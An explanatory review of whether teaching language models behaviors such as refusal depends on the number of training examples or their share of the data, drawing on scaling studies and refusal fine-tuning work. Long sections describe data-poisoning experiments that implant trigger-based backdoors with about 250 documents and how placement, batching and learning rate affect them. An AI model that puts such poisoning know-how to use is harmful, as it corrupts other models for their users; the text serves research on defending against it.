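# Whether Good Behavior in Language Models Depends on the Number of Training Examples or Their Share of the Data

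## Number of examples or share of the training data

A large language model is a neural network trained first to predict text and then to answer questions, write code and carry out tasks. Developers also want the model to refuse to help build a weapon, admit its mistakes, and keep the same values when a user argues against them. They teach these dispositions largely through examples. Some examples are demonstrations, such as a harmful request followed by a refusal, and others are documents that describe or explain the behavior. These examples make up a small part of the training data, and the rest of that data tends to grow from one model to the next.

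Suppose a developer trains a model on 100 million documents, 3,000 of which teach it a behavior, and will train the next model on a billion. If the number of examples matters, the same 3,000 will be enough. If their share of the data matters, the developer needs 30,000, because 3,000 documents would make up 0.0003 percent of the data, down from 0.003 percent. If the training data then grows tenfold again, the developer will still need 3,000 in the first case but 300,000 in the second.

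Interest in the question rose after Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) implanted a simple hidden behavior in models of very different sizes, using about 250 documents for each (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*). They were studying an attack, and whether refusal, honesty and stable values follow the same pattern is a separate question that is harder to test.

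### Training stages and the amount of text

Developers measure text in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes one at a time. *What Survives a Loop?* (2026) uses a common approximation for prose, 0.24 tokens per byte, or roughly four characters per token. A 1,000-token document is therefore about 700 words long, and 3,000 such documents contain 3 million tokens.

Training has stages of very different sizes. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. Midtraining continues this training for a shorter time on selected documents. Fine-tuning then uses a much smaller set of examples, usually requests paired with desired responses. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses, and a scoring rule determines which ones training makes more likely. The developer supplies the prompts and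 the rule but not the responses, so it is less clear what counts as one example in this stage. The stages after midtraining are called post-training.

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient case because the institute published the data for every training stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, midtraining on 100 billion, and then training on 50 or 100 billion tokens of long documents. Fine-tuning, preference tuning (on pairs of better and worse responses) and reinforcement learning follow. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the total for these last three stages, known as post-training, at 45 billion tokens. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes another model that was pretrained on 7.1 trillion tokens, followed by a midtraining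 mix of about 100 billion.

These proportions vary between models. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that "midtraining" has no standard definition, and uses the term for any intermediate phase shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning. SmolLM3's first stage used 8 trillion tokens, and the later stages that could be called midtraining used 3.2 trillion. A share therefore means little unless the stage is specified. The developer's 3 million tokens would be about 0.00005 percent of Olmo 3's pretraining data, 0.003 percent of its midtraining mix and 0.007 percent of its post-training data.

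The amount of text also depends on the size of the model. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) asked how best to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more training text. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). Their three methods of estimating the best division all implied that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate, so a model with twice the parameters should train on twice the tokens. Chinchilla, the model they built to test the prediction, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that became known as the Chinchilla rule.

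Before the Chinchilla rule, most developers trained their large models on about 300 billion tokens, at sizes from 175 billion to 530 billion parameters. A fixed number of examples was therefore also a fixed share of the data, and the distinction hardly mattered. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model with ten times the parameters trains on ten times as much text, so the same examples make up a tenth of their former share.

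Developers now train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, collected figures for 257 base models. Among dense models, which use all their parameters on every token, the median was 1,040 tokens per parameter for those with 1 to 10 billion parameters and 210 for those with 10 to 100 billion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that training a small model for longer costs more but makes it less expensive to run, which saves money overall when many people will use it. At those medians, a model with 5 billion parameters would train on 5.2 trillion tokens and one with 50 billion on 10.5 trillion, only twice as many. Much of the dilution that developers face today therefore comes from longer training at a given model size, and an experiment that stops at 20 tokens per parameter covers only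 the low end of that dilution.

### The two hypotheses

Let D be the size of the training set. Let N*(D) be the smallest number of examples needed at that size for the behavior to reach a chosen success rate, such as refusing 95 percent of harmful test requests.

The fixed-count hypothesis is that N* stays about the same as D grows, so that N*(D) = c for some constant c. The fixed-share hypothesis is that N* grows in proportion to D, so that N*(D) = pD, where p is the required share. Slower growth lies between them. One way to write the whole range is

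N*(D) = kD^γ

where γ = 0 gives a fixed count and γ = 1 a fixed share. For the developer whose data grows tenfold, γ = 0 means 3,000 documents, γ = 0.5 means about 9,500, and γ = 1 means 30,000. A negative γ is possible too, if the other data somehow makes each example more effective. There is no reason to expect one value of γ for every behavior.

A toy model helps to show when each hypothesis would hold. Suppose each example strengthens the behavior by an amount b, and each other document wears away a small fraction f of whatever strength has built up. If n examples lie evenly among D documents, the strength at the end of training is (bn/fD)(1 − e^(−fD)). The behavior succeeds once its strength reaches a threshold T, which gives

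N*(D) = (T/b) × fD / (1 − e^(−fD))

When fD is small, the other documents hardly disturb the behavior and N* stays close to T/b, a fixed count. When fD is large, N* approaches TfD/b, a fixed share. The model simplifies real training, where the rate of wear may not be constant and updates usually shrink toward the end of a run. Still, it suggests that a single behavior could require a fixed count over one range of D and a fixed share over a higher one. Raising fD from 0.1 to 1 increases the requirement by about half, while raising it from 1 to 10 increases it more than sixfold. A flat requirement across the sizes researchers can afford to test is therefore weak evidence about sizes a hundred times larger.

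On this picture, what matters most is f, the extent to which the rest of the data works against the behavior. Some hidden behaviors depend on a nonsense phrase that never occurs in the clean data (the data that does not show the behavior), so nothing there contradicts them. Honesty is different because ordinary web text is full of people who exaggerate, evade and lie.

### How an experiment can separate number from share

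In a common experiment, researchers keep the training set the same size and replace more and more of the ordinary text with examples of the behavior. The behavior gets stronger, and they plot its strength against the percentage of examples. This plot can't show whether the number of examples or their share caused the increase, because going from 0.1 to 1 percent of a million documents also raises the number of examples from 1,000 to 10,000.

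A crossed design is needed, with each of several example counts tried at several dataset sizes. Each cell below gives the examples' share of the data for that combination.

| Number of examples | 10 million documents | 100 million documents | 1 billion documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.003% | 0.0003% | 0.00003% |
| 3,000 | 0.03% | 0.003% | 0.0003% |
| 30,000 | 0.3% | 0.03% | 0.003% |

If the fixed-count hypothesis is right, the success rate stays the same along each row. If the fixed-share hypothesis is right, it stays the same along the diagonal from top left to bottom right, where the share is always 0.003 percent. The usual experiment fills in only one column. A single row is more informative, but if 30,000 examples are far more than enough at every size, the bottom row will show perfect success under either hypothesis. The counts tested therefore have to include some that are too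 low to work.

Model size needs to stay constant as well. Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, and under the Chinchilla rule they also train on more text. If N* is the same for a small model and a large one, dilution may have had no effect, or the large model's faster learning may have cancelled it. Souly and colleagues held model size constant in some of their experiments. They trained models of 600 million and 2 billion parameters on half, one and two times the Chinchilla amount of text, with 100, 250 or 500 planted documents. This crossed design covers only a fourfold range of D at each model size, compared with a more than twentyfold range when they let model size vary too. They also used a method that needed less compute on a larger model. They tested it repeatedly during training, so they could compare runs at the point where each had trained on the same number of examples.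 By then, the runs with a lower rate of examples had trained on more clean data.

Researchers working on older kinds of classifiers called the same problem class imbalance, where one category has far fewer training examples than another. In *Mining with Rarity* (2004), Weiss asked whether rarity is absolute or relative. A category that makes up 1 percent of a dataset has only 10 examples if the dataset has a thousand entries, but 100,000 if it has ten million. He concluded that both kinds of rarity cause trouble, because a learner cannot make out a pattern from too few examples and may fail to find it even with many if other data vastly outnumber them.

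Four years earlier, in *Learning from Imbalanced Data Sets*, Japkowicz had trained small neural networks to sort points on a line into two classes that occupied alternating intervals. She tested all 125 combinations of five numbers of intervals, five training set sizes and five degrees of imbalance. Imbalance did no harm at any training set size when there was only one boundary to learn. With more boundaries it did harm, and the damage did not depend on the size of the training set, so she attributed it to the proportion of examples in each class.

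That result supports the fixed-share hypothesis, at least when the concept to be learned is complicated, but it applies only loosely to language models. Her networks were tiny, and her results varied a good deal between runs. She also measured the gap in error between balanced and imbalanced sets, not the number of examples needed to reach a given accuracy, and she noted that a very small class is harmful in itself. A later review, *A survey on learning from imbalanced data streams* (2022), comes closer to supporting a fixed count in easy cases, because even extreme imbalance does little damage if the classes are well separated and each has enough examples. Imbalance becomes a problem where the classes overlap and the larger one dominates the region they share.

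The complexity of the behavior may matter in language models too. The AI company Anthropic, which took part in the study by Souly and colleagues, says it is unclear whether the same pattern will hold for behaviors more complex than those tested.

"Share" is also ambiguous, since it can mean the examples' fraction of all the data or their fraction of the data that bears on the same situation. *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning* (2026) describes an experiment on the second kind. The researchers taught a grammatical rule to BabyBERTa, a small language model, and varied the size of the training set, the proportion of exceptions to the rule and the number of passes through the data. Accuracy fell gradually as the proportion of exceptions rose. The number of examples also mattered. With no exceptions, the model did better than chance after four passes through 400 examples or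 ten passes through 200, which are similar totals of 1,600 and 2,000 exposures. Experimenters who report a count should therefore say whether they mean distinct examples or exposures. Developers have more reason to worry about contrary examples, like the exceptions in this experiment, than about unrelated data. A few thousand conversations in which an assistant complies with harmful requests may weaken a model's habit of refusing them much more than a trillion tokens of recipes and source code would.

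### What it means for a behavior to be installed

N*(D) depends on a success rate, which depends on the test used to measure it. Researchers who report that training installed a behavior may have tested any of three outcomes.

The least demanding standard is that the trained model shows the behavior on inputs much like the training examples. For example, a model trained on examples of refusing requests for bomb recipes refuses another such request.

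A model that has learned a behavior may still not extend it to new situations, such as a different kind of harm, another language, or a long task in which the harmful part comes late. More examples of the same sort may help little with this, and 3,000 variations on one scenario could well help less than 300 different scenarios. A model may also extend the behavior too far and refuse harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones, which is called over-refusal. A good test therefore includes cases where the behavior should not appear. Souly and colleagues tested phrases that resembled their chosen trigger and checked that the model continued as normal.

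Training methods can also differ in persistence, or how much of the behavior remains after further training on other data. Souly and colleagues taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger phrase, using several ways of mixing the examples into the data. Every version worked almost perfectly at first. Under continued training on clean data, the behavior weakened slowly, and at different rates for different mixtures, so success right after training was evidently a poor guide to how long the behavior would last. The researchers had only three mixtures to compare and declined to say what caused the difference.

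Each outcome has its own N*(D). For persistence, D has to include the training data that comes after the last example. If the developer put the 3,000 documents into a midtraining stage like Olmo 3's, the behavior would still have to persist through 50 to 100 billion tokens of long documents and then all of post-training.

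## Backdoors that needed about 250 documents at every scale

A backdoor is a behavior that a model shows only when its input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. Security researchers study backdoors because anyone can publish text on the web, and some of that text ends up in training data. Backdoors also make it easier to test whether a behavior depends on the number of training examples or their share of the data. If the trigger never occurs in ordinary text, researchers can count the examples in the training set exactly, which they can't do for a behavior like honesty.

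Earlier work on pretraining expressed the size of an attack as a percentage. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on text in which 0.1 percent of the tokens taught one of four unwanted behaviors. Three of the four were still measurable after post-training. For the simplest behavior, producing gibberish after a trigger, they lowered the share in tenfold steps and found that 0.001 percent was still enough. But every model trained on 100 billion tokens, so 0.001 percent was always 1 million tokens, and the experiment could not show whether the share or the number of tokens mattered.

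### The pretraining runs

Souly and colleagues taught the same kind of gibberish behavior to models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, training each from scratch on the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount, which made eight combinations of model and dataset. For each combination, they randomly scattered 100, 250 or 500 documents showing the behavior through the text, and they repeated every run with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

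The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. Their share of the training data varied widely:

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 6 billion | 0.0070% |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 600 million | 24 billion | 0.0018% |
| 2 billion | 20 billion | 0.0021% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
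| 2 billion | 80 billion | 0.0005% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The researchers tested each model by having it continue 300 passages with and without the trigger and comparing the perplexity of the results. Perplexity measures how hard each word is to predict from the ones before it, so it is high for gibberish. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a success. No model learned the behavior from 100 documents, but models of every size learned it from 250, with an increase above 200 by the end of training. At the older benchmark of 0.1 percent, the largest model would have needed about 155,000 documents of this length.

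The runs on the 600-million-parameter model are enough to reject the fixed-share hypothesis for this behavior. The backdoor failed with 100 documents among 6 billion tokens, or 0.0028 percent of the data, but worked with 250 documents among 24 billion tokens, a smaller share of 0.0018 percent. Model size can't explain the difference because it was the same in both cases. The 2-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern.

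It is harder to say how constant the requirement was. The researchers tried only three counts, so the final results show only that the threshold lay between 100 and 250 documents each time. It could have grown by a factor of up to 2.5 undetected. That is consistent with an exponent γ of up to 0.24 across the full 43-fold range of dataset sizes, or up to 0.66 at a fixed model size, where the range is only fourfold.

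Anthropic's charts of tests run during training show the 600-million-parameter model starting to produce gibberish after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents, whichever dataset it was training on. Spacing the documents up to eight times farther apart, from one per 12 million tokens to one per 96 million, caused no obvious delay. The 2-billion-parameter model started after 100 to 200 documents, and the two largest after about 100 to 125. The larger models needed slightly fewer documents even though they read far more clean text between one poisoned document and the next. This may have hidden some of the effect of dilution in the comparison across sizes.

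With 250 documents, the smallest model was the last to learn the backdoor, about three-quarters of the way through training. Its perplexity rose by about 240, compared with 400 or more for the others. With 500 documents, the results for the four model sizes were hard to tell apart. So model size mattered when there were barely enough documents for the backdoor to work.

### Larger changes in the amount of clean data

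Full pretraining runs are expensive, so the researchers tested more extreme ratios in cheaper experiments. They resumed training Pythia 6.9B, an open model, from a copy its developers had released from the halfway point of training. This time, the backdoor was meant to make the model switch from English to German. Across training runs of 300 batches, the researchers varied the share of backdoor examples from 0.1 to 5 percent. The backdoor had similar success rates in models trained on the same number of these examples, even though models at the lowest share were trained on about 50 times as much clean text per backdoor example as those at the highest.

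That is a wide range of shares at a fixed model size, but the runs were short. Three hundred of Pythia's batches hold about 630 million tokens, and if clean data weakens the backdoor slowly, the effect might not show up in so little text.

The researchers also tested whether the amount of clean text a model has already trained on affects how quickly it learns the behavior. They took copies of Pythia from 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches into its original training and trained each on a few batches consisting entirely of examples of the behavior, at the same learning rate. All three learned it after about four batches, so a fourfold difference in earlier training had no effect here.

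The clearest test of dataset size came from fine-tuning GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, to make the same switch to German. The researchers trained it on 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 question-and-answer pairs, using each pair once. With each dataset, the model passed 80 percent success at between 50 and 90 examples of the switch. Fifty examples are 5 percent of the smallest dataset and 0.05 percent of the largest. If the model had needed a fixed share, 50 examples in the smallest dataset would have meant 5,000 in the largest. Even if the number needed rose from 50 to 90 over that hundredfold increase, γ would be only about 0.13.

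Most of these points rest on two or three runs, and many of the points at 100,000 examples rest on only one. The clean data was also more uniform than pretraining text because it was all English questions and answers. Still, this is stronger evidence about dilution than the comparison between models of different sizes, because the model stayed the same while the dataset grew a hundredfold. In fine-tuning experiments on a backdoor that affected refusals, the number of examples also mattered far more than their share of the data.

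### The fitted equation

Souly and colleagues looked for a formula relating success to the two quantities. They used symbolic regression, in which a program tries many combinations of simple mathematical operations and keeps those that fit the data. For the GPT-3.5 runs on language switching, the program produced

success = (2/n)^(0.9^b)

Here n is the total number of training examples and b is the number that show the behavior (the letters meant different things in the toy model above). With no examples of the behavior, the exponent is 1 and success is 2/n, which is close to zero. Each added example makes the exponent a tenth smaller, and as the exponent approaches zero, success approaches 1.

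To find the number of examples needed for 80 percent success, set the left side to 0.8 and take logarithms:

0.9^b = ln(0.8) / ln(2/n) = 0.223 / ln(n/2)

Taking logarithms again gives

b = ln(ln(n/2) / 0.223) / 0.105

For n = 1,000, ln(n/2) is 6.21 and b is about 32. The value of b is about 35 for n = 10,000 and about 37 for n = 100,000. The number of examples required grows only as the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset size, so this hundredfold increase in n adds about five examples.

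All of these values are well below the 50 to 90 examples that GPT-3.5 needed, so the formula is a poor guide to the threshold even within the range the researchers tested. They warn against relying on its form. Many different functions behave alike over that range, and small changes to the data, or to the operations the program may use, can produce a different equation. Extrapolating this one gives the absurd result that the requirement would not reach 64 examples until the dataset held more than 10^82. Even a better fit would not rule out a steeper rise later, since the toy model's requirement is also nearly flat at first.

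### What did change the number of examples

The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model's parameters, affected the number of poisoned examples needed more than the amount of clean data did. In GPT-3.5 runs with 1,000 training examples, lowering the learning-rate setting from 16 to 1 raised the number needed for 80 percent success from 20 to 90. Developers use different learning rates in different stages of training and often lower them during a stage, so a count measured in one stage may be wrong for another, even if the amount of clean data has no effect.

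Models needed more examples to reach the same success rate when those examples were concentrated in fewer batches. A model updates its parameters once per batch, using an average over everything in the batch, and each update is called a gradient step. In the Pythia runs, a batch held 1,024 sequences, so 1,000 examples produced about two updates when they filled half of each affected batch and about ten when they filled a tenth. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of sequential gradient steps that include the behavior, though they did not test this separately.

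If they are right, the number of examples is partly a stand-in for the number of updates. The two numbers are equal in the GPT-3.5 runs on language switching, which used batches of one. They differ in the Pythia runs where whole batches showed the behavior, because four batches contained about 4,100 examples but gave the model only four updates. Those runs also used a very low learning rate, so putting many examples in each batch is not the only reason for the high count. In the 72 pretraining runs, the documents were so sparse that few can have shared a batch. A developer who put 3,000 documents into a handful of batches might therefore get much less from them than by spreading them out.

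Order also mattered. In fine-tuning runs on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, the researchers placed the examples at the beginning, at the end or evenly throughout. Even spacing worked best. Examples at the beginning were mostly ineffective because training on the clean data that followed gradually removed the behavior. Examples at the end worked well if there were at least 100 of them and the learning rate stayed constant, but they had little effect if the learning rate fell steadily during the run.

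When the backdoor examples came last, the model needed more of them after fine-tuning on 10,000 clean examples than on 1,000. Souly and colleagues say they have no good explanation, but suggest that the clean fine-tuning may leave the model in a state where the behavior is harder to learn. The copies of Pythia showed no such effect, though they had already been trained on different amounts of ordinary text. The number of backdoor examples needed can therefore depend on the amount of clean data when they come after it, even if that number hardly changes when the two are mixed.

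Training on clean text after the last backdoor example can undo the backdoor. The researchers trained a nearly finished copy of Pythia on five batches of backdoor examples and then about 1,000 clean batches. The backdoor's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean batches, so it dropped about as much between 10 and 100 batches as between 100 and 1,000. In the Llama runs with all the backdoor examples at the beginning, the success rate fell almost to zero after 100,000 clean examples, no matter how many backdoor examples had come first.

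The toy model assumes a constant rate of forgetting, which would produce exponential decay. The decline in Pythia was slower than that in the long run, so the toy model may overstate the effect of unrelated text. But in the main experiments, the researchers spread their documents throughout training, so the model was trained on new examples until shortly before the final test. A developer who teaches good behavior during midtraining and then moves on to other data doesn't provide those later examples.

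### How far the analogy with good behavior goes

These backdoors were about as easy to learn as a behavior can be. For each one, the model only had to respond to a single phrase with either gibberish or German. Refusing harmful requests is harder because the model has to recognize harm in requests that may have no words in common, and so is being honest about mistakes, because the model first has to notice them. The researchers chose such simple behaviors partly because they could measure them in a pretrained model without further training.

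The clean data also contained nothing that contradicted the response to the trigger, whereas a developer who teaches honesty has to counteract the dishonesty in ordinary text. The experiments with a rare trigger can't show how many examples it takes to overcome that dishonesty, or whether the number grows as the training data contains more of it.

Results on more complicated backdoors suggest that 250 documents are not always enough. Zhang and colleagues tried a fourth behavior that required coherent answers to varied requests, and their models failed to learn it reliably even when examples made up 0.1 percent of the data. That is 100 million tokens, or nearly 240 times the 420,000 tokens in 250 of the gibberish documents. They suspect that the behavior takes more examples, though their models may have been too weak to produce it. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and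 colleagues (2026) tested a more complex behavior after post-training, with a single run per setting. They found that 250 documents had no effect at any of three model sizes and that 2,500 had almost none.

Under the fixed-count hypothesis, the number of examples needed can differ between behaviors, so a complicated behavior might need thousands at every dataset size. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of examples of the behavior and the amount of clean data separately in 161 fine-tuning runs. It found that learning depended on the number of examples, but that it took about 750 to 1,000 of them and enough clean data to keep the behavior tied to its trigger. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that adding clean data in the same format can even strengthen a conditional behavior, so a larger dataset does not always make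 each example less effective.

Broad changes in a model may follow a different pattern from a response to one phrase. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a fraction of the pretraining text and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The damage grew roughly as a power of the corrupted fraction. An honest disposition is arguably closer to this kind of broad change than to a backdoor. However, the researchers compared clean and corrupted models trained on the same number of tokens. A larger fraction therefore also meant more corrupted tokens, so the result is not evidence that share matters more than number.

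Souly and colleagues ran one experiment in which the examples taught a wanted behavior. They treated the switch to German as a stand-in for misconduct and tried to remove it by training on German questions with English answers. They started with two versions of GPT-3.5 that had learned the switch, one from 90 examples among 10,000 and the other from 180. Between 50 and 100 corrective examples greatly weakened the backdoor, and with 100 or more its success rate was below 30 percent, though it did not disappear. In Pythia, 2,000 corrective examples reduced the success rate almost to zero, whether or not the model had first been trained on 52,000 ordinary instruction-following examples.

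The Pythia result also shows that contrary examples can weaken a backdoor much faster than unrelated text. When the researchers continued pretraining on ordinary text, the backdoor weakened only gradually over at least 1,700 batches, or about 1.7 million sequences. Corrective examples nearly eliminated it with about a thousandth as many sequences. The comparison is rough because the two kinds of training used different settings, but it fits the idea that the effect of other data depends on how strongly it works against the behavior.

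It is encouraging for developers that so few examples can correct an unwanted behavior. But this behavior was recent and narrow, and the researchers think the OpenAI service probably changed only a small number of GPT-3.5's weights when it installed the backdoor, which could have made it easy to remove. They measured how often the model still switched to German after the trigger. This tests whether the old behavior was gone, but gives little evidence of how widely the new one applied.

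The researchers also did not vary the size of the dataset. The final training stage contained only corrective examples, so their share of the data was always 100 percent, however many there were. To find out whether the number or the share mattered, the researchers would have had to mix the same 100 corrective examples into 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 others, as they did when they installed the backdoor.

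## Refusals taught by a few hundred fine-tuning examples

Among desired behaviors, refusing harmful requests has the best evidence on how many examples are needed to teach it. Since 2021, several groups have taught it with anywhere from a dozen to a few thousand examples, and most found that a few hundred made a large difference. This doesn't necessarily mean that the number needed stays the same as the dataset grows. If refusals had to make up 2 percent of the fine-tuning data, a small dataset would also need only a few hundred.

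### Early experiments

In OpenAI's *Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset* (2021), Irene Solaiman and Christy Dennison fine-tuned GPT-3 models of 125 million to 175 billion parameters on 80 texts. Each text was a question and answer of 40 to 340 words on a sensitive subject, such as violence, health or political opinion. Human raters scored the models' answers to 40 test prompts by how well they matched the intended position. The models trained on the 80 texts scored higher than the original models, and higher than control models trained on a similar amount of text in a similar style. The improvement was greater in larger models.

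The 80 texts took up about 120 kilobytes, or 0.00002 percent of the size of GPT-3's training data. This is not strong evidence against the fixed-share hypothesis, because the researchers used the texts after pretraining, in a separate stage where they made up 100 percent of the data. The researchers also revised the dataset in response to their evaluations, so finding the right 80 texts took more work than their small number suggests.

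In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses. People generally preferred its answers to those of the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. Only 13 of the 1,000 prompts were toxic or malicious, and the researchers wrote partial or full refusals with explanations for these. The model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. For example, it refused to give out a celebrity's address but told a user how to drug a neighbor's barking dog.

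If the number of exposures is what matters, 13 is also an undercount. The researchers kept a version of the model from between its fifth and tenth pass through the data, so it had trained on those refusals 65 to 130 times in total. Without a comparison model trained on no refusals, it is hard to say how much of the safe behavior came from those 13 examples.

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 general examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and machine-written responses. Each safety example paired a harmful instruction with a safe response, usually a refusal. The researchers trained three models of 7 or 13 billion parameters on these mixtures, with similar results. With no safety examples, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model gave unsafe answers to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions that they checked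 by hand. Its answers became less harmful with as few as 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 were enough for a substantial improvement. Its scores on standard tests of ability did not decline.

Five hundred safety examples were 2.4 percent of that dataset. Bianchi and colleagues always used 20,000 general examples, so the number and the share of safety examples rose together and the results fit either hypothesis. They also say they do not know whether the number needed stays constant as models get larger.

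According to Bianchi and colleagues, Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) showed that safety data had no significant effect on a model's helpfulness if there was enough helpfulness data too. This finding is about side effects and leaves open how much safety data a model needs. Meta's later report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), reports that models with 8 billion parameters needed a higher proportion of safety data than models with 70 billion to be comparably safe. In a dataset of a given size, a higher proportion is also a higher number, so this doesn't favor the fixed-share hypothesis. But it agrees with OpenAI's finding that larger models learn more from the same examples.

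### Newer studies of number and choice

An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, fine-tuned four base models on sets of 1,000 general examples with 100, 200 or 500 refusals added. The general examples came from Alpaca, LIMA and Dolly, the last of which was written by people. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B. Each cell shows the average refusal rate on four sets of harmful requests, then the refusal rate on harmless requests that sound harmful.

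| Refusals added | With 1,000 Alpaca examples | With 1,000 Dolly examples | With 1,000 LIMA examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% / 9% | 22% / 6% | 26% / 6% |
| 100 | 82% / 22% | 87% / 17% | 72% / 12% |
| 200 | 88% / 25% | 91% / 16% | 80% / 14% |
| 500 | 91% / 34% | 92% / 19% | 77% / 13% |

Most of the improvement came from the first 100 refusal examples, as it did for the other models. Across all 12 combinations of model and general data, the models refused 13 to 41 percent of harmful requests with no added refusal examples, 55 to 89 percent with 100, and 69 to 93 percent with 500.

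The refusal rate also depended on the general data. With 100 refusals and 1,000 other examples, Llama refused 87 percent of harmful requests if the others came from Dolly but 72 percent if they came from LIMA, even though the number and share of refusals were the same. LIMA's examples average about 750 tokens, so the refusals may have made up a smaller fraction of the tokens. The datasets also differ in other ways, and the experiment can't show which difference mattered.

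In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) tested 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 safety examples. After training on 256 safety examples and 1,024 general ones, Llama 3.1 8B complied with only 2 percent of the direct harmful requests in each of two standard test sets, which left almost no room for more examples to help. Finding the threshold for direct requests would require testing much smaller numbers. The same model still complied with an average of 21 percent of requests across four harder benchmarks, which included prompts designed to get around safety training. Disguised requests may therefore require more safety examples than direct ones.

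In *SAFECOT*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained models that take both images and text to give a short reason before refusing. They cut the number of unsafe examples from 2,030 to 100 and always paired them with an equal number of general examples. They tested the models on requests that were acceptable with one image but unsafe with another. When another language model judged the responses, the rate of correct refusals was 52 percent with 2,030 unsafe examples and 46 percent with 100, compared with 12 percent before training. When they instead searched the responses for standard refusal phrases, the rate fell from 61 percent with 2,030 unsafe examples to 31 percent with 100.

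This experiment follows the diagonal of the crossed design, so the refusal rate should have stayed level if only the share mattered. The rate stayed nearly level on one measure but halved on the other. Models trained on the smaller datasets also received less training overall, so even a clear decline would have been hard to interpret.

Well-chosen safety examples can make up for having fewer of them. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, added 50 to 1,000 of the safety examples from Bianchi and colleagues to 20,000 Alpaca examples. Without any safety examples, their Llama 2 model responded unsafely to about 58 percent of adversarial requests. With randomly chosen ones, the rate fell to 39 percent at 100 examples, 14 percent at 250 and 7 percent at 1,000.

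The researchers then chose only clear refusals of harmful requests and drew them evenly from different categories of harm. With 150 of these examples, 20 percent of responses were unsafe. Matching that rate would have taken roughly 200 randomly chosen examples. At 1,000 examples, the advantage over random selection had shrunk to less than one percentage point. Pham and colleagues caution that the effect of adding safety examples may differ when the general dataset is much smaller or larger than 20,000 examples.

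Poorly chosen safety examples can make a model less safe. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) took safety-trained models and fine-tuned them on seven ordinary tasks, such as math and translation. Afterward, Llama 3 8B Instruct gave unsafe responses to an average of 20 percent of harmful requests. The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning with one safety example added for every 100 task examples. When they picked the safety examples at random from BeaverTails, a large public dataset, the rate rose to 59 percent, which they think was caused by noisy examples. When they instead picked examples where the model's own response fell furthest short of a refusal, judging by its internal activations, the rate dropped to 14 percent. The number and share of safety examples were the same in both cases, so neither is a good predictor of the result unless the quality of the examples is known.

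### Whether these studies separate number from share

None of the studies here held the number of refusals constant while changing the amount of other data. The table shows what each one varied.

| Study | Safety examples | Other examples | Safety examples' share of the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 80 | None | Always 100% |
| Zhou and colleagues, LIMA | 13 | 987 | Always 1.3% |
| Bianchi and colleagues | 100 to 2,000 | 20,000 | Rose from 0.5% to 9% |
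| An and colleagues | 100 to 500 | 1,000 | Rose from 9% to 33% |
| Kim and Kim | 256 to 2,048 | 1,024 in the main runs | 20% in the main runs |
| Ma and colleagues, SafeCoT | 100 to 2,030 | Same number as safety examples | Always 50% |
| Pham and colleagues | 50 to 1,000 | 20,000 | Rose from 0.2% to 5% |
| Zhang and colleagues, DataRx | About 70 to 100 in the main runs | About 6,900 to 10,200 | About 1% in the main runs |

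Results from different studies can be compared only loosely, because the models and measures differ. An and colleagues and Pham and colleagues both took refusals from Bianchi and colleagues' dataset and general examples from Alpaca. In one study, Llama 3.1 8B refused 82 percent of harmful requests after training on 100 refusals among 1,000 general examples. In the other, Llama 2 7B still gave unsafe responses to 39 percent after training on 100 safety examples among 20,000. Dilution would produce this pattern.

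But An and colleagues made ten passes through their data and Pham and colleagues made three, so 100 examples amounted to 1,000 exposures in the first study and 300 in the second. Pham and colleagues reached about 1,000 exposures with 350 examples, and the rate of unsafe responses was then only 11 percent. The difference in exposures could therefore explain the whole gap, but the models and tests also differed, so the comparison can't settle whether it does.

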